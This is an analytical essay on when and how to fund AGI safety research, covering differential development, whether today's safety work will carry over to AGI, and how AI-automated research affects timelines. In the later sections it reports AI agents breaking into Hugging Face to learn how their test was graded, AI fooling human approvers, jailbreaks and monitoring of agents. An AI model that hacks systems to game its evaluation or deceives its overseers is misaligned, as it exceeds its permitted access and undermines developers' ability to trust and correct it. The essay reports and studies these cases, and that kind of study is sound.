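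*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* presents a mathematical model for funders that gives some support to starting early. In the model, research can lose relevance as AI methods change. The model represents highly serial research by making each addition to knowledge more expensive than the last, and under this assumption funders should spend faster than in the standard case. But they should also spend faster if research is easy to divide among many people, and the paper doesn't explain the serial result.

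In most of the model's scenarios, the best rate of spending is between 5% and 35% of the available capital a year. Actual spending was an estimated 3% at most when the analysis appeared. The model leaves out the possibility that more safety research could make AGI more dangerous, so a funder who isn't sure of the right direction has less reason to spend that quickly.

### Does steering require a known safe path?

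One objection to differential development is that it works only if people know far in advance which paths to AGI will be safe. A funder might want to advance model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans using a learned model of its environment, relative to language models that learn by predicting text. Another might prefer an alternative to machine learning. Either choice requires comparing the safety of systems that nobody has built.

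This is too demanding as a strict condition. If the possible harm and good are equal in size, a push has positive expected value whenever *q* is above one half. But at 0.55 that value is so small that a modest cost or a slightly worse downside can cancel it. The objection is strongest where steering has the most influence, in fields that reinforce early choices. A funder there has to choose while the field is young, when it is hardest to know what the choice will lead to.

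Safety researchers who make this objection also point out that some knowledge is more valuable the earlier it comes. Suppose someone proved that methods like today's can't produce safe AGI, and that the only way forward was a global ban on using them for that purpose. It would be much better to have that proof now than in five years, and better in five years than in ten. If research output grows at a rate of 0.23 per year, as the number of papers at leading AI conferences does, the field will produce about nine times its current yearly output over the next five years and 39 times over the next ten. Much of that work would make a dangerous path more attractive and harder to abandon.

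A proof of this kind would not require anyone to know which path is safe. It is an extreme case of Ord's course setting, and less conclusive results can also help set the course. An experiment that tests whether a training method teaches models to deceive people is useful whether or not it finds deception, because either answer improves the next decision. The benefit lasts only until someone else would have found the same answer, so an early result is most valuable on a question that few others are studying.

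### When waiting is better

Suppose a funder can push now or make a push of the same size after *t* years, and AGI arrives some time after that. Let *a* be the factor by which a lead changes each year, so that it is 0.9 if the lead fades by a tenth and 1.05 if the lead grows by a twentieth. If the chance of choosing the right direction is *q*₀ now and *q*₁ after the wait, waiting is better when:

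2*q*₁ − 1 > *aᵗ* × (2*q*₀ − 1)

The factor *aᵗ* is there because the earlier push has *t* more years in which to fade or grow.

Suppose a ten-year wait raises the chance of being right from 0.55 to 0.9. The left side is 0.8, and the right side is 0.03 if the lead fades and 0.16 if it grows, so waiting is much better either way. If the wait only raises the chance from 0.75 to 0.8, the left side is 0.6. Waiting is still better if the lead fades, because the right side is 0.17, but worse if the lead grows, because the right side is 0.81. If the lead grows by 5% a year, the smaller improvement justifies a wait of less than four years, while the larger one justifies a wait of more than forty.

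If leads fade, waiting can help even a funder who learns nothing, because the effect of a later push has less time to fade before AGI. The funder still has to leave enough time for the research to produce results. Waiting also risks AGI arriving first. An even chance of that halves the expected value of waiting, though in the example of a growing lead, waiting would still be better than acting on a 55% guess.

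Delay can reduce the effect of a push much more while a field is young. In an ordinary Pólya urn, an extra ball has over thirty times as much effect at the start as after 100 draws, so even an eightfold improvement in 2*q* − 1 would not make up for the delay. In the urn where the chances depend on squares, the ball's effect shrinks only about fivefold, so the same improvement would make up for it.

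Knowledge also doesn't improve just because time passes. A funder who holds back money for ten years without paying anyone to compare the options may still be only 55% sure at the end.

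## Whether safety research on today's systems will apply to AGI

A funder who picks the right direction and creates a lasting lead will still gain nothing if AGI is too different from present systems for the research to apply. Researchers disagree about how likely such a difference is, even when they agree on how much work remains to reach AGI.

### Kaufman's conjecture

In July 2017 Jeff Kaufman was interviewing machine learning researchers about the risks of superintelligence. In *Technical Distance to AGI*, he suggested that the largest part of their disagreement about safety research might be over how likely AGI was to arrive soon and look a lot like current systems. He used the example of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on practical problems such as how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its reward. He guessed that if current systems had a 10% chance of leading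 to AGI within ten years, most of the researchers would agree that these problems were very important for safety. If the chance was below 1%, he guessed, they would consider the problems interesting and useful for the present, but not a priority for anyone trying to do good.

Kaufman hadn't yet discussed this guess with any of the researchers. A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), he called it incorrect. He didn't explain why there, but his other posts suggest some reasons.

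The researchers disagreed about more than how similar AGI will be to current systems. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), written the day before the conjecture, Kaufman thought this was the main disagreement between those who wanted to make current systems safer and those who thought it was too soon. But he also described a third group, who wanted a mathematical theory of safe AGI. They disagreed with the others about whether theory can advance without constant testing, and whether safety requires proof.

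Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, doesn't fit the conjecture well. According to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he thought AGI was too many breakthroughs away for anyone to work usefully on its risks yet. He had found deep learning more brittle than he expected, because results often depended on several settings being in just the right range. Kaufman asked him to suppose that AGI needed only more engineering on existing methods. Littman found this hard to imagine, but thought even then he probably wouldn't rank loss of control among the most urgent problems.

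In *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017), Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, said he considered *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* good machine learning research but very unlikely to make AGI safer, because he expected AGI to look very different from today's systems. He and Jeff Kaufman tried to work out why he expected such a large difference, but made no progress.

The conjecture also leaves out how much research would carry over to a different kind of AGI. Some of the people who favoured work on current systems thought AGI was further off but expected the lessons to transfer. Write *p* for the chance that AGI resembles current systems, *s* for the share of the research that applies if it does, and *d* for the share that applies if it doesn't. Then:

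applicability = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

The table uses an invented value of 80% for *s*.

| Chance that AGI resembles current systems | Nothing carries over to a different AGI | A fifth carries over | Half carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 21% | 50% |
| 10% | 8% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

Raising the chance from 1% to 10% makes the research ten times as valuable if nothing carries over, but only about a quarter more valuable if a fifth carries over. Two researchers who both put the chance at 1% could therefore disagree strongly about whether the work is worth doing.

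Kaufman stopped thinking that distance to AGI explained the disagreement, but he still used it to judge the research. In his conclusion, *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), he wrote that work on current systems is directly relevant if few breakthroughs remain. If many remain, he thought, early results can open up later research, but the same work gets easier with time and is more likely to apply. He leaned toward waiting. He thought most of the current value lay in building a field, partly so that machine learning researchers wouldn't come to see safety as something only cranks work on.

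### The 2013 conversation

An earlier version of this dispute took place in October 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was trying to develop a theory of safe superhuman AI. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is an edited transcript of the discussion. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two young scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Amodei later co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and now leads Anthropic.

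The participants mostly argued about design and never tried to settle when AGI would arrive, though they mentioned many timeframes. Amodei supposed that Google might match human vision in 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky spoke of an AGI project 30 years away, and of approaches that would take 50 years longer than his own.

Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably to build a massive patchwork of machine learning and specialised programs, which is very different from what someone would build with safety in mind from the beginning. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of giving such a project results that would make its AI safe. So MIRI didn't expect its research to apply to the AGI that would be built by default. The research would apply only if a project that took safety far more seriously built a different kind of AGI first. Whether it applies therefore depends on whether steering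 succeeds, and anyone who doubts that a small group can change the design of AGI also has reason to doubt the value of the research.

Steinhardt thought that the later in development researchers add safety, the more technical work it takes. Building it in from the start takes the least, but someone has to persuade the team to do so. Yudkowsky agreed that some parts could come from ordinary AI, such as a well-understood vision system that only makes predictions, but he was much more pessimistic about adding safety to the overall architecture of a finished system.

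His main reason was what he called context change. Suppose an AI tries to produce smiles, and at first can do so only by making people happy. It makes people happy in ten thousand tests. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it fills the world with those instead. Its goal hasn't changed, and the tests were accurate when the programmers ran them, but they no longer predict its behavior. Steinhardt and Amodei found this sort of failure implausible because they thought an AI with such a crude grasp of happiness would fail at many other things first. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happy people and manufactured smiles perfectly well, and that the programmers would be the ones who misunderstood.

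Karnofsky wanted to wait for better AI systems to experiment on. He expected the safety problem to be incredibly hard and thought it made little sense to work on it through theory alone. In MIRI's published summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky answers that AI might develop faster than people would like, leaving too little time once the tools are good enough. He also doubts that an AI could be extremely helpful with these problems and still be safe.

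The conversation also shows how hard it is to judge which methods will matter. Yudkowsky said the older, opaque kind of neural network had lost. Steinhardt replied that neural networks were "the hottest thing around" and that the newer kinds were the same idea under a different name. Someone who acted on Yudkowsky's impression would have put little effort into the technology that now underlies every leading AI system.

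### Prosaic AGI

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that safety researchers should focus mostly on "prosaic" AGI, which people could build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, but didn't claim it was the most likely outcome. Much of his argument was about what researchers could do at the time.

Christiano thought most safety proposals depended only weakly on details of future systems such as the exact network design, although uncertainty about those details is the usual reason given for waiting. He also pointed out a limit on how much the details could matter. If the right method depends entirely on which of several designs future systems use, and the most likely design has a 25% chance, researchers who prepare for that design have a one in four chance of doing the right work. Knowing the design in advance would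 therefore make them at most four times as productive. If the most likely design had a 2% chance, the limit would be fifty times. Christiano thought the important choices were large ones with few options, so the penalty for starting early would be modest.

This argument assumes that researchers can list the designs. It works well for prosaic AGI, which by definition requires no fundamentally new ideas, and much less well for an AGI that depends on an idea nobody has had.

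Christiano also guessed that an hour of safety work might be ten times as important if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it would be if AI arrives later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. AGI that arrives soon is also more likely to be prosaic. His guess helps show why Kaufman's thresholds are plausible. If there is a 10% chance that AGI based on current methods arrives soon, and work counts for ten times as much in that case, then that case accounts for just over half of the total importance of safety work. If the chance is 1%, it accounts for about 9%.

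Paul Christiano expected safety research on today's systems to have some benefit even if AGI needs new ideas, since AGI would probably still use many of the same techniques. He proposed iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to judge work they couldn't judge alone, train a better assistant on those judgements, and repeat. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says that even if iterated amplification isn't the answer, it probably shares subproblems with whatever matters later.

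Amodei reached a similar position through different reasoning. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he says that researchers had put far more effort into helping machines predict and act than into giving them complex goals. He wanted work on goals to catch up before AGI, and he wanted safety research to be useful right away so that experiments could correct it. He thought there would probably be time for more balanced progress if AGI needed many new breakthroughs, but that the danger was much greater if it only required scaling up and extending existing methods.

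### DeepMind's plan for continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, takes the prosaic case as its working assumption. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. They see no fundamental obstacle that would prevent the current paradigm, broadly interpreted, from producing AI that exceeds human ability, and they think it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030.

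Shah and colleagues prefer methods that developers could quickly add to the way they already train and run models, even if those methods are imperfect, largely because AGI may arrive early. Some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. Their preference is reasonable even for someone who thinks AGI will probably need new ideas, because if AGI arrives by 2030, developers will have had little time to move away from present designs.

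Shah and colleagues also assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly when the inputs to AI development, such as computation and research effort, increase gradually. They don't assume that capabilities will grow gradually over calendar time. If AI sped up research a great deal, their plan could still work as long as researchers had time to test their methods at each stage. A discovery that produced a huge advance from a little extra research would be a more serious problem, because researchers would have to apply their methods to a system very unlike any they had tested them on.

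Such continuity helps with Yudkowsky's context change, because engineers can check whether a method still works on a slightly more capable system. It doesn't remove the problem, because even a small overall improvement might give a system one new option that matters a great deal, such as a way to hide its actions.

### Motivation before learning

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expects language models to stall before they reach AGI, though he isn't certain. He is preparing for a scenario in which human researchers build AGI with something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex. He believes this algorithm is largely the same for vision, movement and language.

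Byrnes has made his case to Dileep George, an AI researcher who shares this expectation and wants to discover how the algorithm works. Byrnes favors differential development within a single AGI design. He thinks researchers should learn how to give such a system safe motivations before they discover exactly how it builds and uses its model of the world.

The proposal depends on being able to separate the problem of making an AI capable from the problem of making it well-motivated. Byrnes argues that innate human drives, such as the wish for company and the dislike of pain, come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex learns about the world, while these older regions help determine what a person wants. Studying the cortex in more detail would therefore produce a more capable AI but do almost nothing to make it well-motivated. He thinks scientists already know enough about the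 brain's general design to start working on motivation, and that studying certain parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem would help.

A system also wouldn't develop good motives by itself. If its reward were always zero, MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, would act at random forever and never start trying to be kind to the other characters. Byrnes argues that developers can't leave motivation out either, because they want AGI to invent things and run projects, which requires it to pursue goals. Even a harmless-sounding goal such as curiosity could give it a reason to seek control over people who might stop supplying it with interesting things.

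George expects people to notice problems and adapt as AGI gradually develops. Byrnes doubts this, partly because companies could make a lot of money from AI that had no concern for human welfare but behaved well for the time being.

His order is sensible if he is right about the brain, but researchers would have to develop a motivation system without the learning system it is supposed to guide, so they could test it only on simpler substitutes. Littman's complaint that nobody can tell whether untested safety theory is progress applies here too. The research would also probably matter less if AGI develops from language models, which learn much of their behaviour from human writing.

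Byrnes argues that his scenario merits research even if it isn't the most likely one. In his experience, many safety researchers who expect a different one still give his more than a 10% chance. If a 10% chance is enough to make work on current systems important, it should be enough for work on his scenario too.

### Will language models lead to AGI?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, shares Byrnes's doubt that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun believes he already knows how to give safe objectives to a different kind of AI, but Byrnes thinks the plan would fail.

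*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems on which it claims language models have made no progress: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It argues that each requires basic research, so nobody can say how long AGI will take. The dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* presents an opposing argument from the pace of improvement, which holds that GPT-1 wrote at roughly the level of an elementary school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 at that of an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus at that of a graduate student in 2024. The dialogue adds that the models still made elementary mistakes in arithmetic and lagged behind people on ARC-AGI, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles.

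Models have since improved greatly on the original ARC-AGI, and the test's makers have moved on to interactive environments in ARC-AGI-3. This improvement makes it hard to argue that there has been no progress on generalisation. It is much weaker evidence about continual learning, which Khoja and Hiscott also saw as a major obstacle.

Some sceptics think continual learning can't be added to a system first trained to imitate text, and that developers would have to train for it from the start. Others reply that companies already use a lot of reinforcement learning, and that cost may be a bigger obstacle than any technical limit. As training changes, the name "language model" becomes less informative. Whether today's safety research still applies depends on which properties of the system change.

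Even someone confident that language models won't scale to AGI can have reason to work on them. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis was surer than ever that they wouldn't, but still gave about a 20% chance that they would lead to a transformative technology, runaway technological change or human extinction. That is twice Kaufman's upper threshold, though it covers a broader set of outcomes and doesn't have Kaufman's ten-year limit.

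Language models might also be good enough to develop their successor. One reply to Byrnes describes a scenario in which developers train a model with 10²⁹ operations and get something clumsy and unsuitable for many purposes, but just capable enough to design a better kind of AI within another year or two. LeCun and Byrnes would then be right that language models are the wrong algorithm for AGI, but the safety of language models would still matter because they would be doing the research. Methods that keep them honest might not work on the AI they built. According to the reply, nobody can know whether this will happen until someone trains such a model. That seems too strong, because smaller models provide some evidence, but no one has an argument that settles the question.

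### What carried over from 2017

The leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks that learn by gradient descent. Wiedenbeck expected that if AGI used anything like deep learning, it would probably be for specific problems and not as a critical part. He may still be right about AGI, but deep learning is central to every system that has come close. There have also been major discoveries. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, a month before Kaufman's interviews, and the first reasoning models followed in 2024. Some of the changes that were supposed to make 2017 safety research obsolete have therefore already happened.

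Learning from human preferences carried over best to later systems. In the 2017 experiments that Amodei described to Kaufman, people compared pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. A model learned to predict their choices, so people needed to compare only the pairs it was most uncertain about. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Wiedenbeck had looked at the paper on those experiments and thought it very unlikely to make AGI safer.

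The method may still fail with more capable systems. In 2013 Yudkowsky warned that an AI which learns what people approve of will also learn all the ways to fool them. Shah and colleagues give almost the same example, an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong and that people fail to catch when they check them. They suggest having AI systems help people with oversight, which is close to what Christiano proposed. So the research that applied to ChatGPT may need this further step before it applies to AGI.

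Some problems from the period have remained more relevant to later systems than their solutions have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the test they were taking was graded, according to Victoria Krakovna's *Was the HuggingFace hacking incident scheming?* (2026). *Concrete Problems* had warned that systems would exploit the way people measure success, and ten years later developers still can't reliably prevent it. The incident also makes the failures that Steinhardt and Amodei dismissed in 2013 look less far-fetched, since these agents were highly capable and still pursued something their developers didn't want.

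Amodei's other two priorities in 2017 were adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail, and transparency. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, are a closely related newer problem, and Shah and colleagues still expect testers to find new ones. Transparency research in 2017 included making pictures of the concepts inside image-recognition networks. Researchers still study the inside of networks, but they can now also read the reasoning that models write down before answering. Nobody could have tested that method on the systems of 2017, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's advice to wait for better systems.

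MIRI's mathematics has had much less influence on present systems. One of its main problems in 2013, the Löbian obstacle, was how an AI that reasons by formal proof could trust a modified version of itself. Yudkowsky said at the time that the problem might never arise in a real AI, and valued it mainly as a precise place to start. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could learn an unknown goal, which turned out to be closer to the research developers now use. But Yudkowsky's informal arguments about context change and human approval have held up well, perhaps because they depend little on how the AI works.

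People remember these prominent cases partly because they lasted, so they probably make the overall record look better than it is. They also come from a period when the basic training method stayed in use. Continual learning could be a bigger change. Developers now test a model before release on the assumption that its network won't change afterwards. If AGI keeps learning while people use it, a system that passed every test in January could have different goals by June. Shah and colleagues leave this kind of goal drift to future work.

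## What changes when AI does the remaining research

Even a large amount of research could take little time if AI systems did most of it. Suppose AGI needs another hundred years of research at the present rate. If AI takes over after five years and works ten times as fast as people, it finishes the remaining 95 years' worth in nine and a half years, and AGI arrives in under fifteen years instead of a hundred.

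*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives figures that make such a speed-up plausible. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. When the paper came out in March 2025, the computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends multiplied the number of AI researchers that companies could run by about 25 each year. If AI ever did as much research as people and the trends continued, its research effort would be about 25 times as large a year later.

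Results would grow more slowly than effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work and discoveries get harder once the easy ones are gone. Toby Ord describes an economic model with both effects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *C* is the computing power devoted to research, then *C* × *A* is the amount of AI labour, and:

yearly gain in *A* = δ × (*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

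Here δ is a researcher's productivity. More duplication means a lower λ, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. With computing power fixed, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling. If the values are swapped, it falls by about 13%. So even when AI does all the research, progress accelerates without extra chips only if λ is larger than β.

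### When progress sets the pace

In the growth model used so far, research speeds up over time because more people and money arrive regardless of what the research has found. A push of Δ*W* units then gains time equal to Δ*W* divided by the field's speed at arrival. With automation, speed could instead depend only on how much research the field has already done, because better AI is more useful for doing research.

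Let *v*(*x*) be the field's yearly output once it has done *x* more units of work. Each small step takes its size divided by the speed at that point. Adding up the steps, as Ord does, gives the time needed for all *W* remaining units:

*T* = ∫ d*x* / *v*(*x*), from 0 to *W*

A push completes the first Δ*W* units at once. The field still has to do the rest, and it does them at the same speeds as it would have without the push. The time saved is therefore the part of the total that the field would have spent on those first units:

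Δ*T* = ∫ d*x* / *v*(*x*), from 0 to Δ*W*

A small push gains about Δ*W* / *v*(0) in time, which is the work saved divided by the speed when the funder makes the push. The gain no longer depends on the remaining work, *W*, so it is the same however far away AGI is.

Suppose the field now does 1 unit of research a year and each completed unit adds 0.1 to its yearly output. Without a push, the forecast is the same as with 10% growth a year. If 100 units remain, AGI arrives in 24 years in both cases, when the field is doing 11 units a year. But a push of 1 unit brings AGI forward by 33 days if the field's speed depends on the date, and by about 11 months if it depends on how much research has been completed.

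| Remaining work | Time to AGI without a push | Gain if speed follows the calendar | Gain if speed follows progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 7 years | 6 months | 11 months |
| 100 units | 24 years | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 units | 46 years | Under 4 days | 11 months |

The two cases have identical growth curves, so a forecaster can't tell which one applies without knowing what caused the growth.

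Timing matters in the second case too. If a funder waits until the field has done 50 of the 100 units, the field is already moving at 6 units a year, and the same push gains only two months. When speed depends on the date instead, waiting doesn't reduce the gain.

### Why AI research is a mixture

Automation resembles the second case, since an improvement to one AI system can help researchers build the next. But some of what makes research faster arrives independently of these improvements. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and AI will probably automate it first. It will probably automate chip production last, because that requires new factories. Until then, the supply of chips depends largely on earlier investment.

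Even human research effort depends partly on progress, because impressive results attract money. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* introduces Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, in which spending on research accelerates as AGI gets closer.

The two cases can be combined. Suppose the field's speed is *v*(*x*) multiplied by *h*(*t*), where *h* is the part of the speed-up that would have come anyway and equals 1 today. Then a small push gains:

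Δ*T* ≈ Δ*W* / (*v*(0) × *h*(*T*))

Research might become twelve times as fast by the time AGI arrives, with chips and staff that would have come anyway tripling its speed and better AI assistants quadrupling it. In that case, a push worth one year of present output would make AGI arrive four months earlier. It would arrive one month earlier if the whole speedup would have happened anyway, and a year earlier if the speedup came entirely from research improving the AI assistants that speed it up.

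Improvements also take time to reach the next system. Ord calls this delay the generation time. It can be seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for a new training method and decades for a new kind of chipmaking machine. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double in speed with each generation of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year and so on, the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can become arbitrarily short. If it never falls below three months, computers in this example are 32 times as fast after four years.

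A long generation time also makes the effect of a push uneven. A push that produces a new training method a week early may gain months if the method is then ready for an earlier training run, but it gains nothing if the method would have gone into the same run anyway.

### How much research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale it used, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task without a person. At AL3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at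 AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how each kind of task is done, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated it was. So the estimate depends on Anthropic's models correctly judging their own contribution.

The share of tasks that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the time it takes by 90%. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people still have to supervise it and wait for experiments.

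In early September, OpenAI had also reported on its efforts to automate research, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Such interruptions can offset some of the time automation saves.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that better software alone might be enough for runaway progress. According to Forethought's *Our research* page, they base this on evidence about how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms, which suggests that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Training a new system takes months and many experiments need a lot of computing power, but they thought developers might find ways around both obstacles. In a later paper, Davidson expects shortages of training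 data to slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

Ord is more doubtful. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that AI systems' work on their own successors probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. He thinks this depends mainly on what AI research consists of. If it is mostly hill climbing, which means making small changes to existing methods and keeping those that help, current models may be able to do it, and AI could then improve explosively. But progress might instead depend on rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple units (connectionism). He doesn't think AI has yet shown that it can produce such ideas.

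*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists treating AI research as mere programming as a common mistake. Ord thinks that even instantaneous programming might not bring AGI much closer. He points out that mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation, and that calculators automated all of it without bringing mathematics anywhere near a runaway acceleration. He was impressed when an AI disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős, but he distinguishes proving or disproving a statement from inventing a theory such as Claude Shannon's information theory. If AI could replace researchers entirely, he would consider an explosion in AI progress quite plausible.

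Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, but he doesn't rule out that it will arrive within nine months.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. Anthropic's figures are some evidence for such a rapid change, since in six months Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it. They are much weaker evidence against Ord, because at AL4 a person still gives the instruction, so a system could reach that level on every task without ever choosing a good research question.

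If Ord is right that people have to supply the crucial ideas, AI would speed up research only a little. A push would then gain roughly the same amount of time at any distance from AGI, because research would still be moving at close to today's speed when AGI arrived.

### If AI speeds up every field equally

Feedback has little effect on which of two technologies arrives first if it helps both equally. In the earlier example, a dangerous capability has 10,000 units of work left and its field now does 100 a year, while a safeguard has 500 left and its field now does 5 a year. With equal feedback, both arrive in about 24 years, when their fields are working 11 times as fast as they are now. Suppose this speed-up comes from AI assistants that improve as research on the capability advances.

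Five extra units of work on the capability now bring it forward by 18 days, compared with under two days when research speed depended on the calendar date. But the safeguard's researchers also get better AI assistants sooner, which brings the safeguard forward by almost 17 days, so the gap between the two still changes by less than two days. Five extra units of work on the safeguard bring it forward by 33 days, as before, and don't change the capability's date.

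If research runs at 11 times today's speed, a lead of 33 days allows as much research as a year does now. Whether that is long enough depends on who has to use the lead. AI agents could run a year's worth of today's safety tests in that time, but a parliament would struggle to pass a law.

### Which research speeds up most

Automation can change the order in which technologies arrive if it speeds up some research more than other research. Suppose a capability and a safeguard each need ten more years of work at present speeds. If AI speeds up work on the capability tenfold and work on the safeguard fivefold, the capability arrives after one year and the safeguard after two. For both to arrive together, researchers would have to do half of the remaining safeguard work before the speed-up begins.

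In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics. If so, much AI safety research should speed up a lot because researchers can do it on computers, but they will still need a way to tell whether the results are right.

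*Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, treats this as the central difficulty. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In some of this research, as in ordinary science, researchers run an experiment and look at the result. Carlsmith considers such empirical work easier to evaluate than conceptual work, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a very capable AI is trustworthy. He hopes that automating empirical work may help with conceptual work.

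A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought capability research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can judge it by objective results such as revenue and can try again after a failure. Deciding whether an AI is aligned depends on fallible human judgement, and one failure could be permanent. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible. The commenter slightly overstates the contrast, since revenue can also reward an AI that misleads its users. But even a misleading measure gives an automated researcher something to improve, and much of alignment research has no agreed measure.

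*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes how automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI deliberately sabotages it. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment. Developers might then release a dangerous system, wrongly believing that a working safeguard had been developed first.

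People can check only a small part of what AI agents do. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Its monitoring system flagged about 100,000 transcripts each week for further automated review, and about 50 reached a person.

Anthropic's figures on computing power suggest that automation of its safety research is keeping up with automation of its other AI research, at least in quantity. In one week of July, safety work took about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research may take a lot of time without needing as much computing as training a leading model. The figures also cover only one week, and they don't show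 how much of the work was on the questions that are hardest to check.

### What to automate first

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, uses these differences to decide which kinds of automation deserve extra effort. He sees little need for extra effort on automating empirical research, because it requires almost the same abilities as capability research, and companies will develop those anyway. Most of what a push here would achieve would therefore happen without it.

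But if AI agents can run many experiments before they can do good conceptual research, people will need to tell them what to measure. A thousand agents working on a bad test of honesty would produce AI that is very good at passing the test but not necessarily honest. Cotton-Barratt therefore thinks that specifying better targets is more important.

He would probably speed up the automation of conceptual research, though he warns that this could also contribute to dangerous technologies. Researchers could collect examples of good reasoning to train models on, build software that gets more useful work out of existing models, or design benchmarks for conceptual work. The benchmarks would face the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, because someone has to score answers that experts disagree about.

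Cotton-Barratt's last category is direct alignment work, which means making a particular system safer rather than studying how to do so. AI can already check training data for errors or judge another model's answers during training. In the most ambitious version, an AI that sincerely wanted to be better aligned would help decide how its own training should change it. This could use all of the AI's abilities but could go badly wrong if developers were mistaken about the AI's initial motives.

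Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply similar reasoning beyond alignment in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025). They want to accelerate AI applications that would improve human judgement, help groups find and pursue shared goals, or address a specific danger. Funders could pay for the data these tools need, make them easier to adopt and reserve computing power for their development.

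They acknowledge that general AI progress limits how much earlier such tools can arrive, but argue that even a small speed-up could be decisive. The case is strongest for tools that people must learn to trust. A better model might suddenly make a negotiation assistant possible, but governments would probably want to try it on minor disputes before relying on it in a crisis. An early version could be valuable even if a much better one replaced it within a year, because people would already know how to use it.

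Some preparations can't wait for better AI. Political institutions move slowly, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to technology advancing at its normal pace while people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that reforming slow institutions and agreeing to share power after AGI are feasible only before the explosion. One likely reason the agreement has to come first is that a country or company is more willing to promise to share power while it doesn't know who will have it.

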